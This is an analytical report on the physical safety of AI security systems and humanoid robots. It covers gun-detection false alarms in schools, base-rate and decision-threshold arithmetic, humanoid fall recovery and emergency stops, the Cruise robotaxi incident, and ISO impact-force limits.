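The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, as the officers left, one of them thanked the students for not running away and added, "that would have been a real problem". Running would have been a natural reaction to armed men, but the officers might have taken it as confirmation of the alarm. A guard robot could also provoke a natural reaction and then misclassify it. If it advances on a harmless man and he throws up his arms, a classifier may score the raised arms as an attack.

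Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it detects moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This reasoning is incomplete because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with dark skin in poor light if its training images included too few such examples. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would test this. It would not show whether the principal would have called the police about four white boys, which the family also questions.

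### The clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, wore a military costume for a themed dress-up day and carried his clarinet like a shouldered rifle. Software from ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, flagged him. The company's reviewers, who have military or police experience, passed the alert on. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), police heard that a man in camouflage was in the building with a suspected weapon.

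The school went into lockdown while an officer searched the classrooms. WKMG's *Why AI and a student with a clarinet* (2025) reports from the police record that, after another look at the school's cameras, dispatchers told him the weapon might be an instrument. He found the student in the band room and took no further action. The student said he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet.

In Baltimore County, three officials recognised the error within two minutes. The reviewers in the Florida case did not, probably because the costume and pose misled them as well as the software. A second check does little to catch an error if it relies on the same cues as the first. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested another reason to the Post, which is that the person checking will lean towards agreeing when a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter. Both reasons could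 apply.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post, "We don't think we made an error," and said it was better to send the police than not. The company says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but without the number of false alarms, readers can't judge from that figure how reliable an alert is. TechSpot notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy. The school district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats.

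### The share of alarms that are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. Let r be the detection rate, the share of real threats that set off an alarm. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people who set one off, and let π be the base rate. Real alarms then make up rπ of all the people observed, and false alarms make up f(1 − π), so:

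share of alarms that are real = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

SafeGuard's intruder detector has a recall of 0.948, meaning that it detected 94.8% of the intruders in testing. Its precision is 0.971, meaning that 97.1% of its alarms in testing were correct. That precision only holds for the mix of people in the test, and Canh and colleagues do not report what share of them were intruders.

If we assume equal numbers of intruders and harmless people, precision equals r ÷ (r + f), so f = 0.948 × 0.029 ÷ 0.971, or about 0.028. The table applies these rates to 100,000 people in places with different base rates.

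| Intruders among the people observed | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,480 | about 2,550 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 948 | about 2,800 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 95 | about 2,830 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9 | about 2,830 | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when one person in 1,000 is an intruder, about 97 of every 100 people it flags are not intruders.

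The result depends heavily on the assumed share of intruders among the test cases. If a tenth were intruders, the same precision implies a much lower false-alarm rate, about 0.003, and 23% of alarms would be real at one intruder per 1,000. If nine-tenths were intruders, only 0.4% of alarms would be real.

Whether the developers counted people or images also matters, and the paper leaves this unclear. The software processes about 26 images a second, so it has about 260 chances to make a mistake about someone who is in view for ten seconds. If each image carried an independent 2.8% risk, almost everyone in view that long would set off an alarm. The errors are not independent, because the same coat in the same light tends to produce the same score, but the rate per person would still be higher than the rate per image.

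There are other reasons for caution about SafeGuard's figures. They come from employees of the company that developed it, and they include success rates such as 92% and 88% for sets of 20 trials, although 20 trials can only produce multiples of 5%.

Real schools also show that when threats are rare, most alerts are false. In Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, students at 27 high schools walk through scanners made by Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports about 14,000 entries each morning, roughly 30% of which trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next, as of the report. A school official suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, which would make real threats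 even rarer. The scanners may also have missed some weapons. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools.

Baltimore County's inspector general found that fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students count the other 99% as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. This may slightly overstate the software's errors, since an alert about a toy gun or a police officer's pistol might not require a call either.

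The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. With 9,500 cameras, that is about one per camera every two years. Each camera would seem very reliable if judged alone, but the staff would still face a dozen false alarms a day. A large fleet of guard robots would have the same problem, and each robot would also be within reach of the person who triggered its false alarm.

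### The certainty that each response needs

How likely a threat must be before a robot acts depends on what the robot is about to do. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the robot has sensed. Let C_false be the harm done by acting against someone harmless, and C_miss the harm that acting would have prevented if the threat is real. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when the second is larger:

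p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a real attacker would do 100 units of harm, and either backing away or striking would prevent all of it. Backing away from a harmless passer-by wastes a few seconds, say 1 unit of harm, so the robot should retreat whenever p, the probability that the person is an attacker, is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Striking a harmless passer-by might break a child's jaw, say 500 units, so the robot should strike only if p is above 500 ÷ 600, or about 83%.

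If one person in 1,000 is an intruder, an alarm from SafeGuard's detector means about a 3% chance that the person is an attacker, even if every intruder is counted as one. That is high enough to justify the robot retreating but far too low to justify it striking the person. At the same detection rate, a strike would be justified only if the false-alarm rate fell from about one harmless person in 35 to one in 5,300.

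Even a threshold of 83% is too low if retreating would work almost as well as striking. C_miss should count only the harm that a blow prevents beyond what a milder response would prevent. If backing away already avoids 90 of the 100 units of harm, striking prevents only 10 more, and the threshold rises to about 98%.

The formula also needs an accurate value for p, and a classifier's confidence score may not be one. The Kenwood alert, triggered by a bag of crisps, reportedly had a rating of 90%, in a district where fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police. Alerts with high scores may well be right more often than the average alert, but a robot that used 90% as p would have passed the 83% threshold for striking.

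Both companies base their defences on C_miss. Omnilert says that its system flags anything that could be a firearm for trained people to review because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". The argument is sound for that first step, since a review takes only a few seconds and even a very small chance of a gun justifies it. The county's superintendent made a similar point in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying that the program had done its job by prompting people to look.

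The argument does not apply to sending armed officers, because C_false then includes the chance that an officer shoots a teenager. Omnilert seems to accept this, since it also says that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

Alaimo of ZeroEyes says that school and police chiefs want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt", and the alert at Lawton Chiles brought police into the school. A school shooting can kill many people within minutes, so a very large C_miss can justify sending an officer on weak evidence, but it cannot justify the officer treating that evidence as strong on arrival. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warned in the Post of "alarm fatigue", in which people who have sat through many false alarms respond more slowly to a real one.

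Lowering the threshold does not prevent every miss. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was running but raised no alarm before the shooting. The company's chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, no threshold would have helped, because the software had no image of the gun to score. Omnilert faces lawsuits from a survivor over the miss and from the Kenwood students over the false alarm.

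In all these cases, an alert could lead to force only if a person acted on it. ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* describes pairing the same kind of detection with human-piloted response drones at a Florida school. Products that fire in response to a detection reduce human involvement further.

### Vision-language models as judges of threat

A vision-language model describes an image or answers questions about it in words. This could help with unfamiliar objects, because the model does not have to choose from a short list of labels. It might recognise both a clarinet and the music stand beside it. However, it may not be accurate or fast enough to assess threats.

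*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard-detection system tested on a small wheeled robot in a university workshop and hallway. One model wrote a caption for each camera image, and another program marked the regions of the image that mattered most. A language model of the GPT-3.5 generation, now several years old, then labelled the scene as hazardous, as a conflict such as a blocked route, or as clear.

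Researchers compared the system's labels with human judgements on 196 images. The system caught 82 of 97 hazards (a detection rate of 0.845) and raised a false alarm on 20 of 99 harmless scenes (a false-alarm rate of 0.202). At these rates, if one scene in 1,000 contained a real hazard, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable figure, 91.2% correct, from a separate set of 125 trials. In a survey of 30 people, 73% said that the detection helped them feel safer, but this is poor evidence that the robot is safe.

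The test hazards were large printed pictures placed along the robot's route. Using pictures made the experiment safe and repeatable, but a system that responds reliably to printed hazards might also respond to a harmless film poster with a gun on it.

The software also chose its response crudely, by searching each caption for keywords. The word "firearm" set off a siren and a notification, so a caption such as "a sign banning firearms" might do the same. A robot that relies on keywords can raise a false alarm even when its description is accurate.

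Classification was also slow. In the 125 trials, the time from image to verdict ranged from 2.5 to 25.2 seconds and averaged 6.0. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than eight metres in the average delay and 35 metres in the longest. A man who raised an umbrella beside the robot could therefore have walked away before the verdict arrived, and someone else could be standing in his place. In earlier runs, where the delay averaged about 20 seconds, the robot had typically acted before the verdict arrived.

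Newer systems are faster or more accurate. SafeGuard's reasoning step takes about 0.7 seconds in its intruder scenario, though simple rules take less than 0.05 seconds. Yan and colleagues' patrol robot uses Qwen3-VL, a much more recent vision-language model, to look for hazards on the housing estate. Its detection rate ranged from 85% for damaged facilities to 95% for overflowing bins and blocked fire passages, with a false-positive rate below 5%. Yan and colleagues also report an overall miss rate below 5%, which seems inconsistent with the results by category, because even the highest detection rate implies that the model missed 5% of cases.

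These rates are weak evidence of how well the model would assess people or animals, because the robot was looking for things like rubbish and standing water. Sotomi and colleagues do not report results for animals either. A model that identifies a full bin 95% of the time may be much worse at telling a dog that wants to play from one that is about to bite, which can be difficult even for people who know dogs.

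Yan and colleagues also did not let the vision-language model control the robot's movement. A separate planner handles obstacles in less than 0.2 seconds, while staff review the model's findings and decide what to do. This works for a puddle, which will still be there when someone reads the report. But a man walking towards a guard robot may reach it before anyone reads the report, so a robot meant to respond to him must use a faster, cruder program or do something harmless while it waits.

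## Balance recovery and emergency stops that cause harm

A humanoid can hurt a bystander while recovering its balance. An emergency stop can also hurt one, because it may make the robot swing its arms or collapse.

### How a legged robot stays upright

A two-legged robot tips over unless its motors keep correcting its balance. Many times a second, commonly 50, its controller reads the motion sensors, picks a new target position for each joint and drives the motors towards those targets. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong et al., 2025) describes such a loop for the Unitree G1. A neural network, called a policy, sets new targets for 23 joints using the latest readings from the inertial sensor and joint encoders and those from the previous ten steps.

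Each motor then applies a torque that depends on how far its joint is from the target. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, who also worked with the G1, give the formula:

torque = K_p × (target angle − current angle) − K_d × joint speed

K_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and K_d acts like a damper that slows it. If a bystander's leg blocks the robot's arm, the joint stops short of its target, so the motor keeps pushing. For example, with a stiffness of 80 newton-metres per radian and a target half a radian away, the motor applies 40 newton-metres of torque until the policy outputs another target.

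A hard shove calls for a step. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a pendulum of constant height, the robot can come to rest if its foot lands at the right distance from the point beneath its centre of mass:

distance = v × √(h ÷ g)

Here v is the speed of the centre of mass, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call the resulting spot the capture point. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and a shove sends it forward at 1 metre a second, the foot has to land about 27 centimetres ahead. At 2 metres a second the distance doubles. Swinging the arms also helps, because the torso turns the opposite way.

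A learned policy does not calculate this formula, but steps that land near the capture point earn it reward by keeping the simulated robot upright. The formula gives the same spot whether or not a toddler is standing there. The policy from He and colleagues would not detect the toddler either, because it has no camera or lidar input. Huang and colleagues assumed that readings from inside the robot's body are enough for standing up in the settings they had in mind, which is reasonable for a laboratory but not for a crowd.

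### What the reward leaves out

In He and colleagues' first stage of training, the simulated robot earns most of its points for raising its head and body, and some for standing on its feet. It loses points for exceeding torque limits, using energy or changing its commands abruptly. No term penalizes hitting a person. The paper's "safety" scores measure how close the motors and joints come to their limits, because overloading damages the robot, so a policy could score well on them even if the robot kicked a bystander.

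The reward still matters to bystanders because it affects how violently the robot gets up. *Learning to Get Up* (2022) trained animated characters with a reward that increases with head height until the head passes a threshold. He et al. trained a simulated G1 with rewards from that work and compared it with their own system, HumanUP. The table shows the results for getting up from a face-up position.

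| Training | Success | Jerkiness of commands (rad/s³) | Motor effort (N·m·rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards designed for animation | 92.6% | 5.39 | 650 |
| HumanUP, first stage only | 24.8% | 13.70 | 1,311 |
| HumanUP, both stages | 95.3% | 0.56 | 92 |

Robots trained with the animation rewards and robots given the full HumanUP training get up almost equally often, so success rates hardly show how differently they move. The robot trained with the animation rewards gives its motors commands that are nearly ten times as jerky, uses seven times the effort and keeps jumping once it is up.

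HumanUP first trains a policy to get up in any way that works, and the resulting motion takes less than a second. It then slows this motion to eight seconds and trains a second policy to copy it under heavier penalties. Slowing the motion by a factor of four instead of eight left large torques and joint speeds, and a factor of ten made the training fail.

Huang and colleagues found the same tendency. With rewards alone, their simulated robot learned "violent and jerky motions", such as hitting the ground and bouncing. They reduced these motions by gradually tightening the limit on how much change the policy could command in one step. In the torque formula, a tighter limit keeps each target angle close to the current one, so it also limits how hard a blocked limb can push. A tight limit from the start might have kept the robot from learning to get up.

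These measures protect hardware, but they also make the robot gentler to people. Training for robustness is more worrying. Huang and colleagues' robot can stand up despite outside forces and a 12-kilogram load, and HumanUP kept going when people hit the robot with a stick and threw objects at it. A person holding down a fallen robot is another disturbance of this kind. Neither policy has an input that would distinguish a hand from a stick.

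Fallen robots are also getting up faster. He et al. timed the G1's factory routine at nearly 11 seconds and HumanUP at about 6 seconds. *ReLoco* (2026) reports an average of 2.64 seconds over 30 trials on a real robot, and 2.07 seconds from lying face up. Someone who bends over such a robot to help may have about two seconds to move away.

With *StableMimic* (2026), a robot that falls during a movement, such as a dance, gets up without a command and then resumes the movement. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) argues for automatic recovery because a robot without it creates safety risks and often needs human help. That is a fair point, since helpers have to come within reach of the robot's limbs. A robot that waited a few seconds and sounded a warning before getting up would keep most of the benefit of automatic recovery.

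### The blow to a man's nose

Footage that circulated in February 2026 shows a G1 losing its balance while performing in front of a crowd in China. *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* (Landymore) reports that a man who appeared to be the operator tried to grab the robot to stop it tipping over. When it hit the ground, its limbs thrashed and one struck him in the nose. Later in the video he squats, bleeding.

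The usual explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video on 18 February. Chen wrote that reinforcement learning had trained the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that it kicked the man while trying to do so. He also mentioned a possible fracture, but the footage doesn't show whether there was one. Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, a competitor of Unitree, so he may well understand this kind of software, but he also has a commercial reason to blame Unitree's software.

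The timing of the blow is also uncertain. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reports that the robot struck the man as it fell, which would be before any attempt to get up.

The work of He and colleagues also counts somewhat against Chen's explanation. When they tested the G1 in early 2025, its factory get-up routine was one that engineers had written by hand, not one produced by reinforcement learning. The robot would lie flat, prop itself up on its hands, squat and stand in a slow, symmetrical sequence, which does not resemble limbs thrashing in all directions. But Unitree could have replaced the routine within a year, and the robot's owner could have installed different software.

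Alternatively, the program running the performance may have kept running after the robot fell. A policy trained to dance upright has been trained on little sensor data from a robot lying on its side, so its commands may be extreme. Legs also swing faster when they carry no weight. This explanation seems at least as likely as an attempt to get up, and it fits Landymore's observation that toppled G1s in other videos often, but not always, thrash.

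The robot's logs could show which program was in control when it hit the man. If the get-up policy was in control, Unitree could delay the attempt to stand or require a command first. If it was the performance program, the robot needs to detect that it has fallen and relax its joints. In either case, the man was hurt because he tried to stop an expensive machine from falling, as most people would.

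### Why switching off can topple a humanoid

A standing humanoid falls when its power is cut, and the harm depends on its weight and on who is beneath it. A fixed machine is fail-passive, meaning that it remains safe without power or computation, so switching it off is nearly always right. An attendant who sees a humanoid thrashing will also want to switch it off, but someone who reaches for a power button on its back, as an employee did in the Saratov shop, may be standing where it will land.

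In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the fail-passive gap. Safety standards for machinery assume that a machine is safe when its power is off, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand that its software must actively maintain.

Machinery standards define three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power immediately, Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their humanoid's stop to Category 1, but a robot that must keep balancing seems closer to Category 2, unless someone later puts it in a support frame and switches it off.

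To locate the gap, they built a conventional safety system around a G1 that picks up small cubes beside a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detects anyone who enters, and a safety controller then sends the robot a stop message by radio.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a standard Siemens emergency-stop design in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. Its estimated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or about one in 136 million hours, and the switches account for 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of that. In the humanoid's system, a radio link and the robot's balancing software replace the switches, and nobody has established how often that combination fails. The overall failure rate therefore can't be calculated, however reliable the light curtain is. They found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids that covers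 this step, though work on one, ISO 25785-1, had begun.

They also estimated how long each stage of a stop takes:

| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio link delivers the stop message | 30–39, with a limit of 192 |
| Robot receives the message | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

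Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to assume an ordinary radio delay. If the delay reaches the 192-millisecond limit, after which the system treats the connection as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. In either case, the robot's own movement takes up most of the time, and people have to stay farther away when the robot takes longer to stop.

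In 12 trials, Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways while the robot was working, and each time the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. They have not yet published stopping distances at different speeds or a success rate for stops triggered by a person walking in. All four researchers work for Siemens, which makes the safety controller, though their main finding is a limit on what such equipment can do.

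A harder stop is not always safer, because braking too sharply can make a walking robot fall. If the stop message arrives while the robot has one foot in the air, it generally cannot freeze and must first finish the step, placing its foot near the capture point. A bystander may therefore see the robot take another step towards them after someone has pressed the stop button.

The robot also stays balanced only while its software, sensors and motors keep working, and a strong push could still knock it over. An emergency stop that depends on the balancing software is unreliable when that software caused the emergency.

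### Predicting whether the robot can stop

Since a stop can fail, it would help to know in advance when it will. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a program that makes this prediction continuously for a G1. They define the value of a state x, meaning the robot's posture and motion at one instant, as:

V(x) = probability that the robot, if told to stop in state x, reaches a set standing pose in time without falling, colliding or exceeding its joint limits

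The robot counts as stoppable in that state if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. If the prediction drops below α, the monitor can trigger a stop before the situation gets worse.

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for such a complex machine, so the researchers estimated it by simulation. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They then simulated the stop from the recorded states, labelled each attempt as safe or unsafe, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. Most states are easy to classify, so each new round of simulation concentrated on states like those the network had misclassified.

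This let the monitor recognise 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation with 7,339 examples, while ordinary sampling needed 12,564 to reach 89.2%.

In a test on five new runs by the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but gave false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. The researchers labelled the recorded states as safe or unsafe by replaying them in the simulator, so these figures measure how well the monitor predicts simulated stops, which may differ from real ones.

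Floors are one source of error. In simulation, recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when friction increased. On a grippy floor, a robot that brakes sharply can tip over the edge of its feet instead of sliding slightly. A monitor trained for polished tiles might therefore do worse on rubber matting.

In this task, an unsafe stop typically occurred when the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something as it moved into the standing pose. Most of the unsafe stops were not falls. The stopping program had learned to reach the standing pose without accounting for the robot's surroundings. In an exhibition hall, a robot that moves its arms into a default position during an emergency stop could hit the person whose approach triggered the stop.

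Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, the second of four levels in an industrial scale of reliability, because it can recognise more than 99% of unsafe states with the right threshold. This argument is weak because the monitor also flagged 38% of safe states at the setting that recognised 99.4% of unsafe ones. If one state in 100 were unsafe, fewer than three alarms in 100 would be real.

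A 99% success rate also matches SIL 2 only for safety devices used about once a year or less. For devices in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote five months later that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

A monitor also needs a better fallback for when the robot can no longer stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between stopping upright and letting the robot go down. One network estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable for several consecutive steps. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the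 joints resist movement but no longer hold the robot up.

The stopping program succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts, starting from a wide range of recorded human movements. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second, but stopping became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3. In a harder test, the researchers triggered ten stops near the riskiest moment of each of 59 recorded movements, including dancing and fighting. The stops failed in only 9 of 510 attempts during movements with low risk scores, but in all 30 during those with the highest scores. A show operator could use such scores to cut moves during which an emergency stop would fail.

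The system is also very cautious about approving a stop. According to Long and colleagues, it approves only 3.89% of the states from which stopping would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals are correct. If both rates come from the same 179,650 attempts, the system approved about 113,000 stops, although the robot could have stopped successfully in more than 173,000 attempts. The robot would therefore have collapsed needlessly in roughly a third of the cases where it could have stayed standing.

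Whether this is too cautious depends on the harm that each error does. Let p be the probability that an upright stop succeeds, C_fail the harm from a failed stop and C_fall the harm from going down deliberately. Trying to stop is better when:

p > 1 − C_fall ÷ C_fail

Long and colleagues require p to be at least 0.90, which would be the right threshold if a failed stop did ten times as much harm as a deliberate fall. That ratio may hold for a robot running down an empty corridor. If a child is standing next to a slow-moving robot, a failed stop and a deliberate fall could be about equally harmful, and the robot should try to stay up even when its chances are poor. The system cannot adjust the threshold for this because neither network has any information about the child.

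### Falling with less damage

Early research on controlled falling imitated how people break a fall, according to *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025). Later methods spread the impact over several points of contact or turned the robot so that a sturdier part landed first.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two programs on a G1 robot. The first monitors the robot's motion for signs that a fall has become unavoidable, and the second then takes over and moves the robot to limit the damage. The team tested it in falls off a step, backwards, sideways, and over a rope while running at 3 metres a second. Long and colleagues report that the first program gives more than 0.4 seconds of warning, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

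Meng and colleagues want to limit damage to the robot's expensive sensors and motors, partly so that researchers can attempt more aggressive experiments. A robot that twists to save its head could land on a spectator it would otherwise have missed. The same method could probably protect people if the simulation included them and the reward penalised falling towards them, but the robot would then need to know where they are. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) takes a step towards this by adding vision, which most earlier fall policies lacked, though the vision is intended to help the robot cope with different terrain.

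One advantage of padding is that it needs no prediction. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid partly covered in deformable material and trained to land on the padded parts. The tests included cutting the robot's power while it danced. The trained landing needs working motors, but the padding is passive, so it would still cushion the robot if the software crashed. It might also soften the blow to a person.

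### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

A car stays upright when it stops, but its engineers still have to decide where it should stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along the road because its software made it pull over. Cruise (2024) commissioned an analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and filed it with a Californian regulator.

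A Nissan with a human driver had hit the woman at about 35 kilometres an hour and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before reaching her and hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. To avoid her, it would have had to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

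The car stopped within two seconds but stood still for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove on about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, with the woman underneath. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without checking.

Two errors together caused the car to start moving again. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have triggered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this side impact it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop.

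The collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this response. The object's position did affect it. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software registered as a fault.

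The video that Cruise showed journalists ended before its car hit the woman, so it left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Koopman (2024), whose analysis draws on the commissioned report, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut 24% of its workforce.

Pulling over makes sense after a robotaxi scrapes another car, because a vehicle standing in traffic may cause a second crash. After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the robotaxi should probably stay where it is until a person has checked underneath, even if it blocks the road. Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid that has knocked someone down, because it needs working software even to stand still, and switching it off could make it fall on that person.

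## Injury, damage and the effect of a crowd

The same kick from a humanoid could bruise one spectator and break another's jaw. The injury depends on speed, weight, the body part hit, the size of the contact area, and whether the person can move with the blow or is trapped against something. Engineers of factory robots have combined these factors in a formula, but the limits it uses come from tests on adults.

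### The formula for a safe speed

The formula appears in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. It treats a collision as two masses, the robot and the body part it hits, with a spring between them that represents the flesh. Each mass is an effective mass, which counts only the share of the robot or person that takes part in the blow. A kicking leg, for example, has a smaller effective mass than the whole robot because it swings from the hip.

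Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step. After contact, the spring compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then the flesh has absorbed this much energy:

energy = ½ × μ × v²

Here v is the speed at which the two approached each other, and μ is the reduced mass, which comes from:

1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

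A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. If F_max is the largest force allowed on that body part, setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max ÷ √(μk)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. Once a robot is much heavier than the body part it hits, making the robot heavier adds little to the force, but doubling the speed always doubles the force.

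F_max marks the onset of pain, not injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the specification lists limits for 29 places on the body, and that some of these limits come from a study of 100 people. The permitted force is twice as high in brief contact, where the person can recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains that a limit of 140 newtons therefore allows up to 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 after that.

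The table applies the formula to a robot part with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, which is an assumed value for a small humanoid's kicking leg. The body values are those reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

| Body part | Basic force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed if the person can recoil (m/s) | Top speed if trapped (m/s) |
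|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

A free hand gives way when hit, so the robot may move almost five times as fast as it could if the hand were against a wall. The specification lowers the force limit for trapped people but still calculates as if they could recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that this may underestimate the risk, especially to the neck, hands and arms. The last column uses their stricter method, which treats a trapped body part as immovable, so that μ equals the robot's effective mass.

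A force does more harm when it is concentrated on a small spot. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that this is why pressure and force have separate limits. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and tools, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. Where pressure is the limiting factor, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, so a robot's flat forearm may move faster than its fingertip.

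The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, incorporates the specification's content. According to Zanella and colleagues, its Annex M contains the methods and limits for contact unchanged. The new edition also classifies only particular applications as collaborative, and no longer the robots themselves. This makes sense because an arm that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife.

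### Why the limits do not cover a child's head

The ISO specification explicitly excludes robots used outside industry, although ISO says its principles can be useful elsewhere. Its pain limits are based on healthy adults, and entering values for a smaller head in the formula is not enough to adapt them to a child.

The head of a dummy representing a child of three to five weighs 2.7 kilograms. Entering that figure in the formula instead of the adult figure of 4.4 raises the permitted speed from 0.25 to 0.28 metres a second. A child's head is also much less stiff than an adult's, according to slides on collision testing published by NIST, the American measurement and standards institute, and lower stiffness raises the permitted speed further. The formula would therefore let a robot hit a small child's head faster than an adult's. It lacks a value for the force a child's head can bear, which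 tests on adults do not provide.

Children are also shorter, so a bumper that would hit an adult's shin can hit a toddler in the chest or face. ISO's draft standard on contact with machinery, *Safety of machinery*, would not cover a blow to the face, because its limits apply to the body only up to the shoulders.

If a robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the most sensitive one, the face. For a common industrial arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms, Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 0.15 metres a second if the person can recoil and 0.10 if not. An adult walks about ten times as fast. A dancing humanoid could hardly keep to such a limit, so its audience's safety depends mainly on their distance from it.

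### The energy of a kick and a fall

A rough calculation gives the scale of the danger from a humanoid. Suppose a leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms is moving at 5 metres a second. Its energy is:

½ × 3 × 5² = 37.5 joules, or about 38

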